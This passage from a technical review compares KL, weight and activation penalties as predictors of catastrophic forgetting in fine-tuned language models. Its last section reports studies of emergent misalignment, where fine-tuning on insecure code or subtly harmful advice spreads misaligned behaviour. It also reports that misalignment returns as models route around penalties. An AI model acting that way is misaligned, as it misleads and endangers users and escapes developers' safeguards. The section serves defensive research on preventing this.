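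KL doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the weights, because its formula contains only output probabilities. It is also zero between different weights that compute the same function, such as the ReLU neuron's (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001), although EWC penalizes the move from the first to the second heavily. Coordinates still affect the size of each gradient step, so two runs with the same KL-penalized objective but different coordinates can stop at different models.

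### Changes on other inputs

KL divergence measures changes only on the inputs used to compute it. Suppose a layer with matrix W maps an input x to a Gaussian output with mean Wx and variance 1 in every direction. The KL divergence between the output distributions before and after an update ΔW is ½‖ΔWx‖², in either order. The table applies this formula to the four updates of W₀ = diag(10, 1) from earlier sections, with e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1).

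| Update | KL if inputs are always e₁ | KL if e₁ and e₂ are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| P = diag(√2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q = diag(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S = diag(0, √2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| T, a rotation of the inputs | 0.015 | 0.5 |

If all inputs are e₁, a KL penalty doesn't restrict S. Scaling S up a thousandfold would not increase the penalty, although it would ruin the output for e₂.

The last column matches the raw-weight distance because the inputs cover both directions evenly. In general, the average divergence is ½ · tr(ΔW · C · ΔWᵀ), where C is the average of xxᵀ over inputs. When C is a multiple of the identity matrix, this is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW. For a linear layer, penalizing that norm is the same as using a KL penalty with all input directions treated as equally common. This is a poor approximation to KL on typical inputs, but it also limits changes along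 input directions that are absent from the training data.

Suppose a language model's answers to a task's prompts are each scored between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average score can't change by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the average divergence on those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change in accuracy to ten percentage points. A small divergence on other prompts doesn't guarantee this limit. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound for text from an earlier task, and argues that a penalty on current-task prompts prevents forgetting only if the two kinds of data are similar enough. This fits the translation study by Scholz and colleagues, where a KL penalty on translation prompts barely protected general abilities.

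Averaging can also hide large changes on rare prompts. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a behavior from one in a million to certainty on one prompt in a thousand, and changes nothing else, the average reverse KL is only 0.014 nats.

Developers can deliberately add inputs. Rudner and colleagues penalize a network's outputs at "context points", which they draw from a distribution to cover more of the input space. According to Lambert, OpenAI instead added next-word prediction on pretraining text to the RL objective for InstructGPT, an early chat model trained on human feedback, because performance on public language benchmarks had dropped.

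### A KL penalty on a restricted model

Adding a KL penalty doesn't widen the set of models that LoRA can reach. When e₁ and e₂ are equally likely, P, Q and S all have a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model, but a rank-1 LoRA can produce only P and S. If the task requires Q, training will produce a different model, however weak the penalty is.

The identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*) holds for every policy, so the best reachable model is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). This model can still be quite unlike π*. Dymetman shows how in a toy example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which happens in 35% of the base model's sequences. The trained model chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so its last token can't depend directly on the first. As the penalty weakens, π* approaches the base model filtered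 for correct sequences. But at β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, because copying the previous token is the easiest way for it to be correct. The other six correct sequences have about 49% of the probability in the filtered base model. At β = 0.1, the trained model puts 97% on 000 alone.

Dymetman didn't test LoRA, and a low rank restricts a model differently than a short memory does. The example shows only that a KL penalty may not preserve variety when the model can't represent the penalized optimum.

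Collapse also occurred when the model could represent π*. Starting from the base model with a small β, gradient ascent moved toward a single sequence before it got near the optimum. Starting from a solution for a larger β greatly reduced the problem.

### Does policy gradient find the nearest successful policy?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that on-policy RL stays close in KL even without a penalty. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, their argument treats training as repeated rounds of two steps:

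1. Filter the current policy πₜ for successful answers. By the lemma above, the result qₜ is the always-successful distribution with the smallest KL(q‖πₜ).
2. Among the policies the model can represent, choose the πₜ₊₁ with the smallest KL(qₜ‖π).

Policy gradient, the basic method behind most RL for language models, raises the log-probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward. Failed answers have no reward, so each update raises the average log-probability of answers from qₜ, which is a gradient step toward the goal of step 2. According to the theorem, training then converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) among those the model can represent.

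The detailed version of the theorem assumes a finite set of answers and an exponential family of models, in which every answer has positive probability. It also assumes that the family contains a perfectly successful policy. Such a policy gives failures zero probability, so the family can contain one only as a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't form an exponential family, and present the theorem as an explanation for a tendency.

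The most doubtful assumption is that each round completes the minimization in step 2, or comes close enough that the errors over all rounds have a finite sum. Ordinary policy gradient instead takes one small step and then draws new samples.

A three-answer example shows that this matters. Suppose the base model gives two correct answers 40% and 10% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. Training adjusts one score per answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the policies form an exponential family. Completing step 2 gives the filtered policy, 80% and 20%, after one round. But with exact gradients and very small steps, each correct answer's score rises at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the more common answer's score rises faster. When the success rate reaches 99%, that answer accounts for 97% of all correct answers instead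 of 80%, and its share keeps rising toward 100%. The errors in step 2 shrink roughly as 1/t, so their sum is infinite.

Policy gradient does not reach the nearest successful policy here, but it comes close. At 99% success, its reverse KL is 0.76 nats, against a minimum of 0.64. If training continues indefinitely, the KL approaches log(1/0.4) = 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the filtered policy. With SFT on only the rarer correct answer, it would approach log(1/0.1) = 2.30. So on-policy training favors nearby solutions in this example, as Shenfeld et al. expect, but it loses variety that the nearest solution would keep.

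*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same drift for GRPO, a widely used form of policy gradient that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. A small simulation with three correct answers confirmed it. Even when all answers started equally likely, chance differences in sampling grew until one correct answer dominated. The reward can't prevent this because, as Dymetman notes, it is the same for every policy that always succeeds. A KL penalty does distinguish between these policies.

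Training on on-policy samples also doesn't ensure that a model stays close to the base model if the training signal pulls it away. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model sees extra feedback and acts as a teacher for every token the model writes. Both methods train on the model's own answers. After training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, the self-distilled model scored 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before any of this training. The GRPO model ended above the base model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did.

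The theorem is about reverse KL, but Shenfeld's team found in experiments that forward KL best predicts forgetting. If the base model sometimes fails, forward KL is infinite for any policy that always succeeds. At any given success rate below 100%, though, the same policy is nearest to the base model under both forward and reverse KL. That policy keeps the base model's relative probabilities among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones.

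### Distance between hidden activations

Between weights and outputs lie the hidden activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, use them for a penalty called LDIFS, short for "ℓ₂ distance in feature space":

d = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖Φ(xᵢ) − Φ₀(xᵢ)‖².

The sum runs over N fine-tuning inputs xᵢ. Φ(xᵢ) joins activations from several layers of the fine-tuned network into one list, and Φ₀(xᵢ) is the same list for the base model. Training adds a multiple of d to the loss. Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and applied the penalty to its image encoder but not to the final classifier, which training adjusts for each new task. They included several layers because preserving only the last layer's activations did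 little to reduce forgetting.

Like KL, this distance depends on the choice of inputs and doesn't change when the weights are rewritten in other coordinates. Unlike KL, it can be nonzero when the output hasn't changed. Moving the ReLU neuron from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) multiplies its hidden activation by 1,000, so for the input 1 the squared distance is 998,001. The distance can also stay the same when weights after the last recorded layer change. If Φ contains only this neuron's activation, cutting the outgoing weight from 1 to 0 sets the output to 0 without changing the distance.

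Activation distance and weight distance also ranked fine-tuned models differently. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite photos, models trained with LDIFS ended up further from the base model in weights than models trained with L2-SP, which penalizes squared weight distance, but closer in activations. Their activations stayed closer even on photos of traffic signs and everyday objects, although the LDIFS penalty used only the satellite photos. Penalizing activation changes on one kind of image can therefore constrain behavior on others, presumably because the model uses the same internal features for both.

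## Which distance predicts forgetting

When two distances rank the same fine-tuned models differently, they can't predict forgetting equally well. Shenfeld et al. (ICLR 2026) compared nine distances and found that forward KL, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best.

### Four tasks learned by SFT and by RL

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions, and tool use (writing correct calls to software). They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-weight model, to pick up a can with a simulated robot arm. For each task they trained many models with SFT and with RL, varying the learning rate and other settings. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The SFT examples for mathematics, chemistry and the robot came from other models (DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and RT-1), and the team kept only the successful ones.

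To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six older benchmarks, including ones for common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. For each method, they drew a curve through the best combinations of performance on the new and old tasks. As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the old tasks stayed nearly level with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. On chemistry, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

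### A digit task with many right answers

To compare many distances over many runs, the team needed a model that takes less compute than a language model, so they trained a small three-layer network on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. For digits, any label of the same parity counts as correct, so a picture of a 4 can be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. This task, ParityMNIST, has many perfect solutions, just as a question to a language model has many correct answers. The team trained the base network on 500 pictures of each kind, with digit labels drawn at random from the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it only on digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

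The SFT experiments used two arbitrary labelings. One labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. The other labeled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. Suppose the base network gives each of the five correct labels a probability of 20%, and fine-tuning leaves 1% on each correct label it no longer favors. Forward KL is then about 2.08 nats for the first labeling and 1.44 for the second, although both networks always get the parity right.

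Each method produced about 500 networks, including checkpoints from the middle of training. When the team plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, the RL and SFT networks fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The two labelings gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting but followed the same curve.

The team then made "oracle" labels, drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base network. That distribution is the base network's own, with the wrong labels removed and the rest rescaled. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off.

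These two experiments are stronger evidence than the curve, because the team set the distance through the labels instead of only observing it. They show that SFT doesn't inherently cause forgetting. But they don't isolate the effect of KL, because fitting the oracle labels requires very little change to the network, which probably also keeps its weights and activations close to their starting values.

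### The model's own answers or its mistakes

To test whether RL's advantage comes from using the model's own answers or from lowering the probability of wrong ones, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with four methods:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Other models | SFT | SimPO |

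1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains the model to imitate the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer correct answers over wrong ones, with both taken from fixed datasets. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which use the model's own answers, caused less forgetting and reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence. Adding wrong answers made little difference, whether the answers came from the model or from fixed datasets. The comparison is imperfect because SimPO's loss also differs from GRPO's in other ways. The team chose SimPO because simply lowering the probability of wrong answers made training unstable.

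Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with other tasks and models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. On Countdown, GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 60.4 percentage points and its average on other tasks by 0.5. SFT on answers from a larger Llama model raised accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 36.4.

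Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL method, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot similarly little on most tasks. Fresher data reduced forgetting in SFT. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts and trained on the correct ones, it forgot little or nothing.

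### Nine distances on the small network

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to predict the small network's forgetting from each distance. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Distance from the base network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
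| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The team measured all four output distances on the digits. They also considered the rank of the update, but every method produced full-rank updates, so rank couldn't distinguish the methods.

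The gap between forward and reverse KL is small. At a given accuracy both have the same nearest policy, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one as a general rule. The distinction matters more when explaining why a model forgets. For example, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that a robot model trained on several tasks in turn forgot little with RL and much with SFT. It attributes this to forward KL, arguing that SFT raises the probability of recorded actions however unlikely they were under the base model. But raising the probability of actions that were unlikely under the base model mainly increases reverse KL, not forward KL.

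The Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting surprisingly badly. The team computed the Fisher values on the old task, and for small changes, a distance weighted by the full Fisher matrix approximates KL on that task. It should therefore have had an advantage over distances measured on the new task. Many networks may have moved too far for that approximation to hold, since the highest learning rate was more than 300 times the lowest.

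Fitting a quadratic curve could also put some distances at a disadvantage. A distance might rank all the networks correctly by forgetting and still get a low R² because forgetting rises quickly at first and then levels off. Rank correlations would avoid this problem, but they probably wouldn't help the activation distances, because the team found that these followed different curves for different training methods.

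Another measure of internal activations did separate RL from SFT in language models. It compares which texts the base and fine-tuned models represent as similar to one another. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, with about the same accuracy on the new task. The size of an activation change may therefore matter less than whether the relationships between inputs are preserved.

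### The weaker fit in language models

In the language-model experiments, the quadratic fit between forward KL and forgetting had an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.96 for the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the estimates and note that the errors of the fit average zero. The errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this is not evidence for their explanation.

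Chen and colleagues tested the same relationship on two small models. In the table, self-SFT means training on the base model's own correct answers. Each cell gives forward KL on the new task, then the average drop in performance on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
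| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

In every row, GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest loss. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the model with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. GRPO on Countdown gave the Llama model a KL of 70.6 with no loss on other tasks, while Self-SFT on knowledge questions gave the Qwen model a KL of only 3.0 and a loss of 14 points. Over all 18 models, the correlation between KL and loss is 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit).

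Values in the hundreds suggest that the numbers are totals over whole answers, so differences in answer length could distort comparisons across tasks. Length is a less convincing explanation for the disagreements within a row.

The Self-SFT results also show a limit of the oracle experiment. The Llama model lost 34.6 points after Self-SFT on knowledge questions, with a KL of 39.3, even though it trained on correct answers sampled from the base model. Such answers come from the base model's filtered distribution, which is what the oracle labels represented in the digit task, so the model should have forgotten very little. Reaching even a 99% success rate requires a forward KL of at most 4.6 nats, so the model ended up far from the nearest successful policy.

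A likely reason is the small number of samples. A network with ten possible labels can learn their probabilities from a modest dataset. Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt, out of a practically unlimited number, and trained on the correct ones twice. A model can lower its loss by memorizing those answers, which moves it away from the distribution they came from. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task.

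In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) studied a different kind of fine-tuning, in which chat models learn new facts from documents. They used two collections, one of 5,000 invented news stories and one of biomedical texts. Across training methods, KL and forgetting had a moderate positive correlation on one collection and often a negative correlation on the other. Each correlation was computed from only six points, so neither result is firm.

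In their models, the more an ability had improved between the pretrained model and the chat model, the more it declined in ordinary fine-tuning, with a correlation of about 0.9. Instruction following, mathematics and programming declined most, whereas general knowledge barely changed. A single KL value for the whole model can't show which abilities are at risk.

### The new task's prompts or the old ones

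Developers can easily measure KL on the new task because they already have the prompts. But forgetting happens on other prompts, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why a shift on the new task's prompts should damage performance on others. They did find that in the digit task, training steps with a larger change in KL on digits tended to point more directly toward higher loss on clothing.

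The earlier bound based on Pinsker's inequality, which *TMS* (2026) proves in a looser form, requires KL on the old prompts and rules out little at the distances that occur in practice. Once KL passes 2 nats per answer, the limit √(KL/2) exceeds 1, so the bound allows a score between 0 and 1 to change by any amount. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores declined as KL from the starting model grew, with most training settings below 0.3 nats per token. At 0.3 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 30 nats.

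Experiments support measuring drift on the old task's inputs. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares a memory that attaches new information to short sequences of tokens with two ways of using LoRA, in models that learned several tasks in turn. Changes in internal representations of an old task's inputs closely tracked the rise in loss on that task, with a rank correlation of 0.85 over 18 combinations of task and method, while changes on generic text did not. In one comparison, the memory method changed representations of generic text by only 6.1%, against 30.3% for LoRA with merging after each task, but its loss on old tasks rose by 0.69, compared with 0.46 for LoRA.

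*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* argues that earlier studies underestimated forgetting in RL because they used old or narrow datasets, which base models may already have seen. It trains the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B on five recent tasks in turn: medical images, navigation, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five tasks |
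|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO. CPO, the paper's own method, adds a penalty for moving the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. RL lost less than SFT, but GRPO without the penalty still lost almost 11 points, and GSPO lost 14. The KL penalty, which used only prompts from the current task, improved final accuracy somewhat in this model but not consistently across model sizes.

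For GSPO and CPO, the paper also measures KL on each old task, relative to the model just after it learned that task. CPO had much lower KL and less forgetting. Two methods are too few to establish a correlation, but the result shows that RL can cause substantial forgetting.

### An RL model with a larger KL and less forgetting

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, describe a case that seems to contradict the KL account. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions from the collection Shenfeld's team used for chemistry. The RL model ended farther from the base model in KL than the SFT model but kept more of its old abilities.

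They looked for an explanation in the model's circuits, which here means sets of attention heads that together produce a behavior. To find a circuit, they paired each chemistry question with an altered version, such as one with the answer options swapped. They gave each head a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of its activation came from the altered question. They then adjusted these numbers so that the model gave the altered question's answer with as few replaced heads as possible. The heads that were still replaced at the end formed the circuit.

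The base model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the base circuit, only slightly more than the roughly 46% that a random selection of the same size would include. The RL model's circuit had about 296 heads and included 68%, clearly more than the roughly 51% expected by chance. Repeating the search on the unchanged base model would show how close to 100% the overlap could realistically get.

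Several features of the experiment weaken it as a counterexample. According to the methods section, the team trained the RL model starting from the SFT model. The RL model's larger KL could therefore come from the additional training, and its better retention could come from RL repairing damage done by SFT. Jin and colleagues observed such a recovery in their card-game models. However, a plot of circuit overlap shows both methods starting from the base model, so the procedure isn't entirely clear.

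Rojas Nunez and colleagues also say they measured KL on the old benchmarks, whereas Shenfeld's rule concerns KL on the new task. They describe the KL comparison but don't give values. A model can have a larger KL on old prompts and still forget less if it rephrases its answers but gets them right, because the bounds only limit how much performance can change. The circuits come from chemistry questions, so their overlap doesn't directly show whether the model preserved the heads it uses for common sense or programming.

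### Forward and reverse KL to a different policy

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why RL forgets less that defines "forward KL" and "reverse KL" relative to the optimal policy for the new task, π*, rather than the base model. Their forward KL is KL(π*‖π), which SFT minimizes if its examples come from π*. Their reverse KL is KL(π‖π*), which RL with a KL penalty minimizes.

Distance from π* and distance from the base model are different quantities. A model that has reached π* has zero forward and reverse KL to it, but can still be far from the base model. For example, if the base model succeeds half the time and β is 0.1, π* is 0.69 nats from the base model in reverse KL. The finding that forward KL to the base model predicts forgetting therefore doesn't conflict with the claim that SFT causes forgetting because it minimizes forward KL to a target.

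RL minimizes reverse KL to a target, which is often called mode-seeking because a model can minimize it by fitting one peak of the target and ignoring the others. SFT minimizes forward KL, which is mode-covering because it heavily penalizes missing any peak. RL nevertheless keeps old skills better than SFT, and Chen and colleagues used a simulation to explain why. Their target consisted of two bell curves on a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task.

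When the trained model was a single bell curve, reverse KL caused more forgetting than forward KL, as is usually expected. At the same progress on the new curve, the model's overlap with the old curve fell by 0.70 with reverse KL and 0.64 with forward KL, on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. The order reversed when the model had two curves, one of them already on the old peak. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost unchanged. Forward KL also shifted probability away from the old peak, where overlap fell by 0.12. When the second curve started further from the new peak, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

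The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of KL direction. As *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out, the forward objective fitted only data from the new peak, while the reverse objective fitted a target that included the old behavior. Forward KL also needed a learning rate 15 times that of reverse KL to learn the new peak.

The simulation is also difficult to apply to language models. In RL, π* includes the base model's preferences because of the KL penalty, yet removing that penalty hardly increased forgetting in most of the experiments. The experiments with fresh data are therefore better evidence than the mode-seeking account that on-policy training matters.

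### Which strategies carry over to other tasks

Even an accurate distance on the new task leaves out what other tasks require. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, include this in a simplified model of reasoning. For each prompt x, the model first chooses a strategy z and then writes an answer. If training changes the strategy probabilities on prompts xᵢ, their theorem gives the effect on another prompt x′:

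π(z|x′) ∝ π₀(z|x′) · Πᵢ [π(z|xᵢ)/π₀(z|xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ).

Here π₀ is the base model, and c measures how much the model's internal features for two prompts, xᵢ and x′, overlap. When c is zero, training on xᵢ has no effect on x′. When c is positive, a strategy that became more likely on xᵢ also becomes more likely on x′.

Suppose there is one training prompt, c is 1, and the base model uses algebra 50% of the time, exhaustive search 20% and a remembered result 30%, on both prompts. Algebra and search both solve the training prompt. With a very weak KL penalty, RL drops the remembered result and keeps the ratio between the other two, as in the filtered base model. SFT on a demonstration that uses search makes search certain. The chance of choosing the right strategy on the other prompt then depends on what that prompt requires:

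| Strategy the other prompt requires | Base model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 50% | 71% | 0% |
| Search | 20% | 29% | 100% |
| Remembered result | 30% | 0% | 0% |

On the training prompt, reverse KL is 0.36 nats for RL and 1.61 for SFT in every row. RL is closer to the base model and preserves more strategies. But it fails completely when the other task needs a strategy that training suppressed, while SFT does best when the demonstrations happen to use the right one. Each method's KL on the new task is the same in all these cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

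The theorem assumes that training doesn't change the model's features and that the features of different training prompts don't overlap. Both assumptions are strong simplifications for a language model, but the theorem's qualitative prediction that the effects of RL and SFT vary by task matches the experiments. Cheng and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT on mathematics, one with RL on mathematics, and one with RL on mathematics and programming. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult science questions, ACPBench of planning problems, and HaluEval of yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains false information.

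| Benchmark | Base | SFT | RL, math | RL, math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 46.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 49.7 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 72.1 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 20.6 |
| Instruction following | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 30.6 |

On GPQA-Diamond, which none of the training targeted, the SFT model beat both RL models. The SFT model also learned far more mathematics, so this comparison isn't at equal performance on the new task. Elsewhere the SFT model got much worse, with scores falling on 10 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics.

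Some of that collapse probably comes more from a change in how the model responds than from a loss of knowledge. A model that guessed on yes-or-no questions would usually score well above zero, so a score of 0.0 suggests that the SFT model rarely gave an answer the test could grade. The RL models have milder problems of the same kind. On one tool-use prompt, the math-trained model made the correct call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, and the test marked the response wrong.

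Forgetting also depends on the teacher. The SFT examples came from Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family as the student. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same examples, its scores fell on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, with GPQA-Diamond dropping from 38.1 to 32.8. They suggest that Qwen3-32B uses strategies closer to those the Qwen student already tends to use. If so, forward KL should be smaller for the Qwen student than for Gemma after the same training, which would be simple to add as a measurement.

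## Which penalties stop unwanted behavior from spreading

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for closeness penalties because a useful penalty has to stop harmful behavior from spreading beyond the field the training data covers, while still letting the model learn from that data.

### Harmful advice with and without penalties

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) tested defenses that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA on four datasets, one of code with hidden security flaws and three of subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples.

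The test for general misalignment used eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, each in three formats. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The same grading, applied to answers to held-out questions from the training field, measured narrow misalignment. A good defense should preserve narrow misalignment, because in the experiment it represents whatever unusual task a customer wants to teach.

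The KL penalty compared the outputs of the tuned and base models on the fine-tuning examples. The activation penalty was LDIFS, applied to every fifth layer. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, and removes it afterwards. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant. The team also mixed harmless instruction examples into the data, increasing its size by 5%. They chose these at random or selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probability than the aligned model does, leaving out refusals.

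The table gives the results for the 7B model trained on medical advice.

| Defense | General misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% | 11.21% |
| Activation penalty, strength 1.0 | 20.21% | 51.27% | 11.08% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% | 2.88% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% | 0.54% |
| KL penalty, strength 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% | 0.25% |
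| Preventive steering | 0.17% | 29.67% | 1.88% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 52.47% | 4.75% |
| Random safety data | 4.42% | 52.00% | 13.33% |
| Selected safety data | 1.48% | 52.35% | 10.62% |

At a strength of 0.1, the KL penalty reduced general misalignment by 90% to 92% on each of the four datasets, and by 86% to 100% in the 32B model. It also made the models learn less. On legal advice, for example, the 7B model's narrow misalignment fell from 22.7% to 8.7%.

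Learning less from the training data explains only part of the drop in general misalignment. At a strength of 0.03, the KL penalty halved general misalignment on the medical data without reducing narrow misalignment. On code, it cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, while narrow misalignment barely changed. On legal advice, the same strength lowered general misalignment only from 25.3% to 18.4%.

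Selected safety data gave the best combination of low general misalignment and preserved narrow misalignment, but the 32B model needed more of it. After training on medical advice, that model's general misalignment was 7.9% with 5% added data and 1.2% with 20%, and its narrow misalignment was near 59% in both cases. With the KL penalty, the same model had 2.5% general and 37.7% narrow misalignment.

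Each of these figures comes from a single training run. For the KL penalty on legal advice, the paper reports general misalignment of 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another at the same setting, so small differences between methods mean little. The team also chose the penalty strengths after seeing results on the same datasets. They picked a strength of 0.1 because it cut general misalignment by more than 90% and kept some narrow misalignment, so KL's position in the comparison partly reflects that choice.

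### Why the activation penalty did nothing

Kaczér and colleagues tried activation penalties with strengths from 0.01 to 1.0. On the medical data, general misalignment stayed between 20.2% and 21.7%, and narrow misalignment between 51.3% and 53.3%. Any penalty that restricts training should eventually hinder the narrow task too, as the KL penalty did. The activation penalty was therefore probably too weak to matter even at 1.0, or the software did not apply it as intended. The KL strength of 0.1 and the activation strength of 1.0 are in different units, so the larger number doesn't mean a stronger penalty.

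*BLOCK-EM* (2026) shows that restricting activations can limit the spread of misaligned behavior. It identifies a small set of internal features that control this behavior and penalizes increases in their strength during fine-tuning. Across six training domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without reducing performance on the target task. LDIFS penalizes changes in all activation directions equally, including those unrelated to misalignment.

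Misalignment returned under prolonged training, apparently because the model learned to produce the same behavior through other features or layers. KL penalties have a similar weakness. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

### New arithmetic and Faroese

A penalty meant for harmful data would also apply to customers with harmless data, so the team tested two unusual but harmless tasks. In the first, the model simplifies arithmetic expressions in which the operators have new meanings. For instance, if "+" and "×" swap meanings, 4 + 2 equals 8. In the second, the model answers questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

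| Task | Base model | Standard SFT | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| Redefined operators, three versions | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% |
| Faroese questions | 0.0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |

The KL penalty completely blocked learning of the redefined operators but did no harm in the Faroese task. An obvious explanation is that the correct answers in the two tasks differ in how likely they are under the base model. A model trained on ordinary arithmetic gives nearly all its probability to 6 as the answer to 4 + 2, so answering 8 incurs a very large KL penalty. In the Faroese task, the answer is a phrase from the passage. Once the model has learned to reply with just that phrase, copying the right words may not be very unlikely under the base model.

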